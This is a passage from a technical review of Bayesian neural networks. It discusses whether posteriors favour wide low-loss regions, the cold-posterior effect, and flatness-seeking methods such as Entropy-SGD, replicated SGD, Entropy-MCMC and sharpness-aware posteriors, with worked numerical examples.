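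When cooling improves predictions, the ordinary posterior was giving too much weight to volume and too little to fit. This is consistent with volume strongly influencing where draws land, but that volume includes huge numbers of settings that fit the data badly. Claim A needs the volume to be in wide regions of low training loss. Marek and colleagues saw the difference in their two-dimensional slice, where the ordinary likelihood spread well beyond the three trained networks while the cold likelihood was concentrated closely around them.

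Cold samples are more alike, so averaging them removes fewer mistakes. This could explain why cooling hurts without augmentation, so those results don't show that it hurts by favouring sharper regions. Testing claim B would require comparing the accuracy of single draws at matched training loss.

### Entropy-SGD and its inner loop

A separate line of work adds a preference for wide regions to the training method. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, adapted local entropy to networks with real-valued weights. Instead of minimising the loss L(w), their method maximises

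F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ‖w − w′‖²) dw′.

The integral sums over all settings w′, with less weight on those with a high loss or far from w. A large γ restricts it to the immediate neighbourhood of w. F can be higher in a broad valley than in a deeper but narrow one.

The integral is far too hard to calculate, but its slope has a simple form. The direction that increases F fastest points from w towards the average of w′ under the distribution inside the integral. Entropy-SGD estimates this average with an inner loop:

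1. Start an "explorer" copy of the weights at w.
2. Move the explorer by SGLD for between 5 and 20 steps, with an extra force pulling it back towards w.
3. Keep a running average of its positions, with more weight on the later ones.
4. Move w part of the way towards this average, then start again.

Suppose w is 5 and the loss has two equally deep valleys, one of width 0.9 centred on 4 and one of width 0.1 centred on 6. If the pull towards w is weak, a well-mixed sampler spends 90% of its time in the wider valley. Its average position is 4.2, so w moves towards 4.2.

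In 2016, Chaudhari and colleagues reported test errors comparable to those of strong baselines, so the main gain was speed. Recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, trained about twice as fast as with SGD. In *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) reported the first consistent improvement in accuracy over SGD on image classification, which they credit to a refined training schedule. As in earlier work, γ starts small and grows, so that training first moves towards a broad region and then settles near the bottom of it.

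Both papers add so little noise that the inner loop does much less sampling than its description suggests. In the 2020 version, the setting corresponds to β = 2 × 10^8 for the average loss. With 50,000 examples, the ordinary posterior has β = 50,000, so the inner loop runs at a temperature about 4,000 times lower. Apart from the randomness of the batches, it is close to a short run of gradient descent. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the method resembles SGD with averaged weights, and the averaging might account for some of the benefit.

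### Several copies that attract one another

Replicated SGD avoids the inner loop by training several copies of the network together. Its loss is the sum of the copies' losses plus a penalty on each copy's squared distance from their common centre. In the version Pittorino and colleagues tested, each copy trains separately for a few SGD steps, then all the copies move towards the centre. This pull grows 10,000-fold during training, until the copies reach almost the same point and any of them can serve as the final network.

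This favours wide regions because every copy needs a good setting close to the others. Even three copies have a noticeable effect. They can run in parallel, so training takes about as long as with ordinary SGD, although it uses more hardware.

Pittorino and colleagues applied replicated SGD and Entropy-SGD to modern image networks, including ResNets and EfficientNets. Both methods gave lower test error than standard training for the same amount of computation. They also found solutions whose training error rose less when random noise changed each weight in proportion to its size. These results support a link between width and generalisation, but the methods change the path of training as well as the width of the final region.

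### Adding width to a posterior

*Entropy-MCMC* (2023) uses a similar idea for sampling. It adds a guiding variable a, with one entry for each weight, and samples both together from

p(w, a) ∝ posterior(w) × exp(−½γ‖w − a‖²).

Langevin steps update the weights w and the guide a together, and each pulls on the other. The method needs no inner loop, so it takes less computation than earlier ones based on local entropy. The marginal distribution of a is the original posterior blurred by a Gaussian. Blurring makes narrow peaks much lower but hardly changes broad ones, so the guide should draw the weights towards flat regions.

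But blurring only spreads probability locally and doesn't move it between distant regions. The weights themselves keep exactly the original posterior, because integrating the Gaussian factor over a gives the same constant for every w. In the long run, the method therefore favours wide regions no more than ordinary sampling does. Any benefit must come from what happens before the chain has explored the whole posterior, or from using the guide's position to make predictions.

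*Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) changes the target distribution. Its sharpness-aware posterior bases each setting's probability on the worst training loss within a small distance instead of the setting's own loss, so a setting at the bottom of a narrow valley loses most of its probability. In experiments with several approximate Bayesian methods, the change improved the accuracy of the averaged predictions and made their probabilities more reliable.

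The earlier one-weight model shows how much these changes differ. It has one broad valley of width 1 and 200 narrow ones of width 0.01. Suppose the narrow valleys are evenly spaced and the Gaussian that ties the variables together has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Sampling distribution | Share of draws from the broad valley |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 33% |
| Smoothed posterior | 33% |
| Two copies tied to a common centre | 65% |
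| Three copies tied to a common centre | 85% |
| Posterior based on the worst loss within 0.005 | 100% |

Smoothing helps a method that searches for the highest point, because it lowers each narrow peak to about 38% of its original height and leaves the middle of the broad one unchanged. Local entropy therefore makes sense as a training objective, even though smoothing doesn't change each region's share of posterior draws.

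A more recent sampler favours flat regions while using about as much compute as SGD. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2025) derive a rule that links the amount of noise to the temperature, so that the sampler approaches a Gibbs distribution biased towards flat regions. They prove a bound on its expected excess loss and report consistently strong results on standard image benchmarks.

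### If the posterior already favours wide regions

If claim A were true and people could sample the posterior exactly, adding a preference for width would seem unnecessary. It may help in practice because the chains are too short. Sommer and Rügamer describe samplers that start from trained networks and sample for about as long as the training took. The chains stay close to their starting points, so gradient descent largely determines which region they sample. A preference for width can then lead to a better region, even if exact sampling would have favoured that region without it.

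This probably explains some of the gains, since even the HMC chains didn't fully mix. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a chain can look stable yet need exponentially long to explore the rest of the posterior. But short chains can still predict well. SGLD came within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with about a thousandth of the computation. In a more recent comparison that Sommer and Rügamer cite, sampling a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90% for an average of independently trained networks.

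Many methods described as Bayesian don't sample the posterior. Mean-field inference, for example, usually fits bell curves around one solution, so it never compares the total volumes of different regions. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that people often picture the posterior as a set of isolated bell curves, although near a minimum there are many directions in which the weights can change freely. In these approximations, a preference for flatness favours wide regions, which the full posterior would favour by adding up volume.

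Approximating the posterior can also produce a cold-posterior effect. In the two-weight model with training input (1, 1), a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the exact posterior variance of the output on that input is about 0.01. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent and gives about 0.02, and cooling it to T = 0.5 corrects the error. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that cooling can recover the exact posterior's predictions in Gaussian models of this kind. But cooling makes the prediction worse on the input (1, −1), where the exact variance is 2 and the approximation again gives about 0.02.

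This is a good explanation of flat-seeking methods when their baselines are approximations. It also fits a recent result, cited by Sommer and Rügamer, that approximations that seek flat regions still predicted less well than sampling.

The remaining possibility is that the exact posterior doesn't favour wide regions, as in the binary perceptron. The long HMC chains can't rule this out. They reached connected regions with varied predictions, but HMC moves through connected regions, so it would reach them even if isolated solutions held most of the posterior mass. Izmailov and colleagues accept that undiscovered regions could contain most of the posterior.

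The cold-posterior effect suggests that volume sometimes has too much influence, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because that volume could be in one wide region or in countless narrow ones. Short chains and local approximations are enough to explain why a preference for width helps today's methods, so its success isn't evidence against claim A. A more direct test would be to run long chains on the same network with and without the preference, then compare the test accuracy of single draws with the same training loss.
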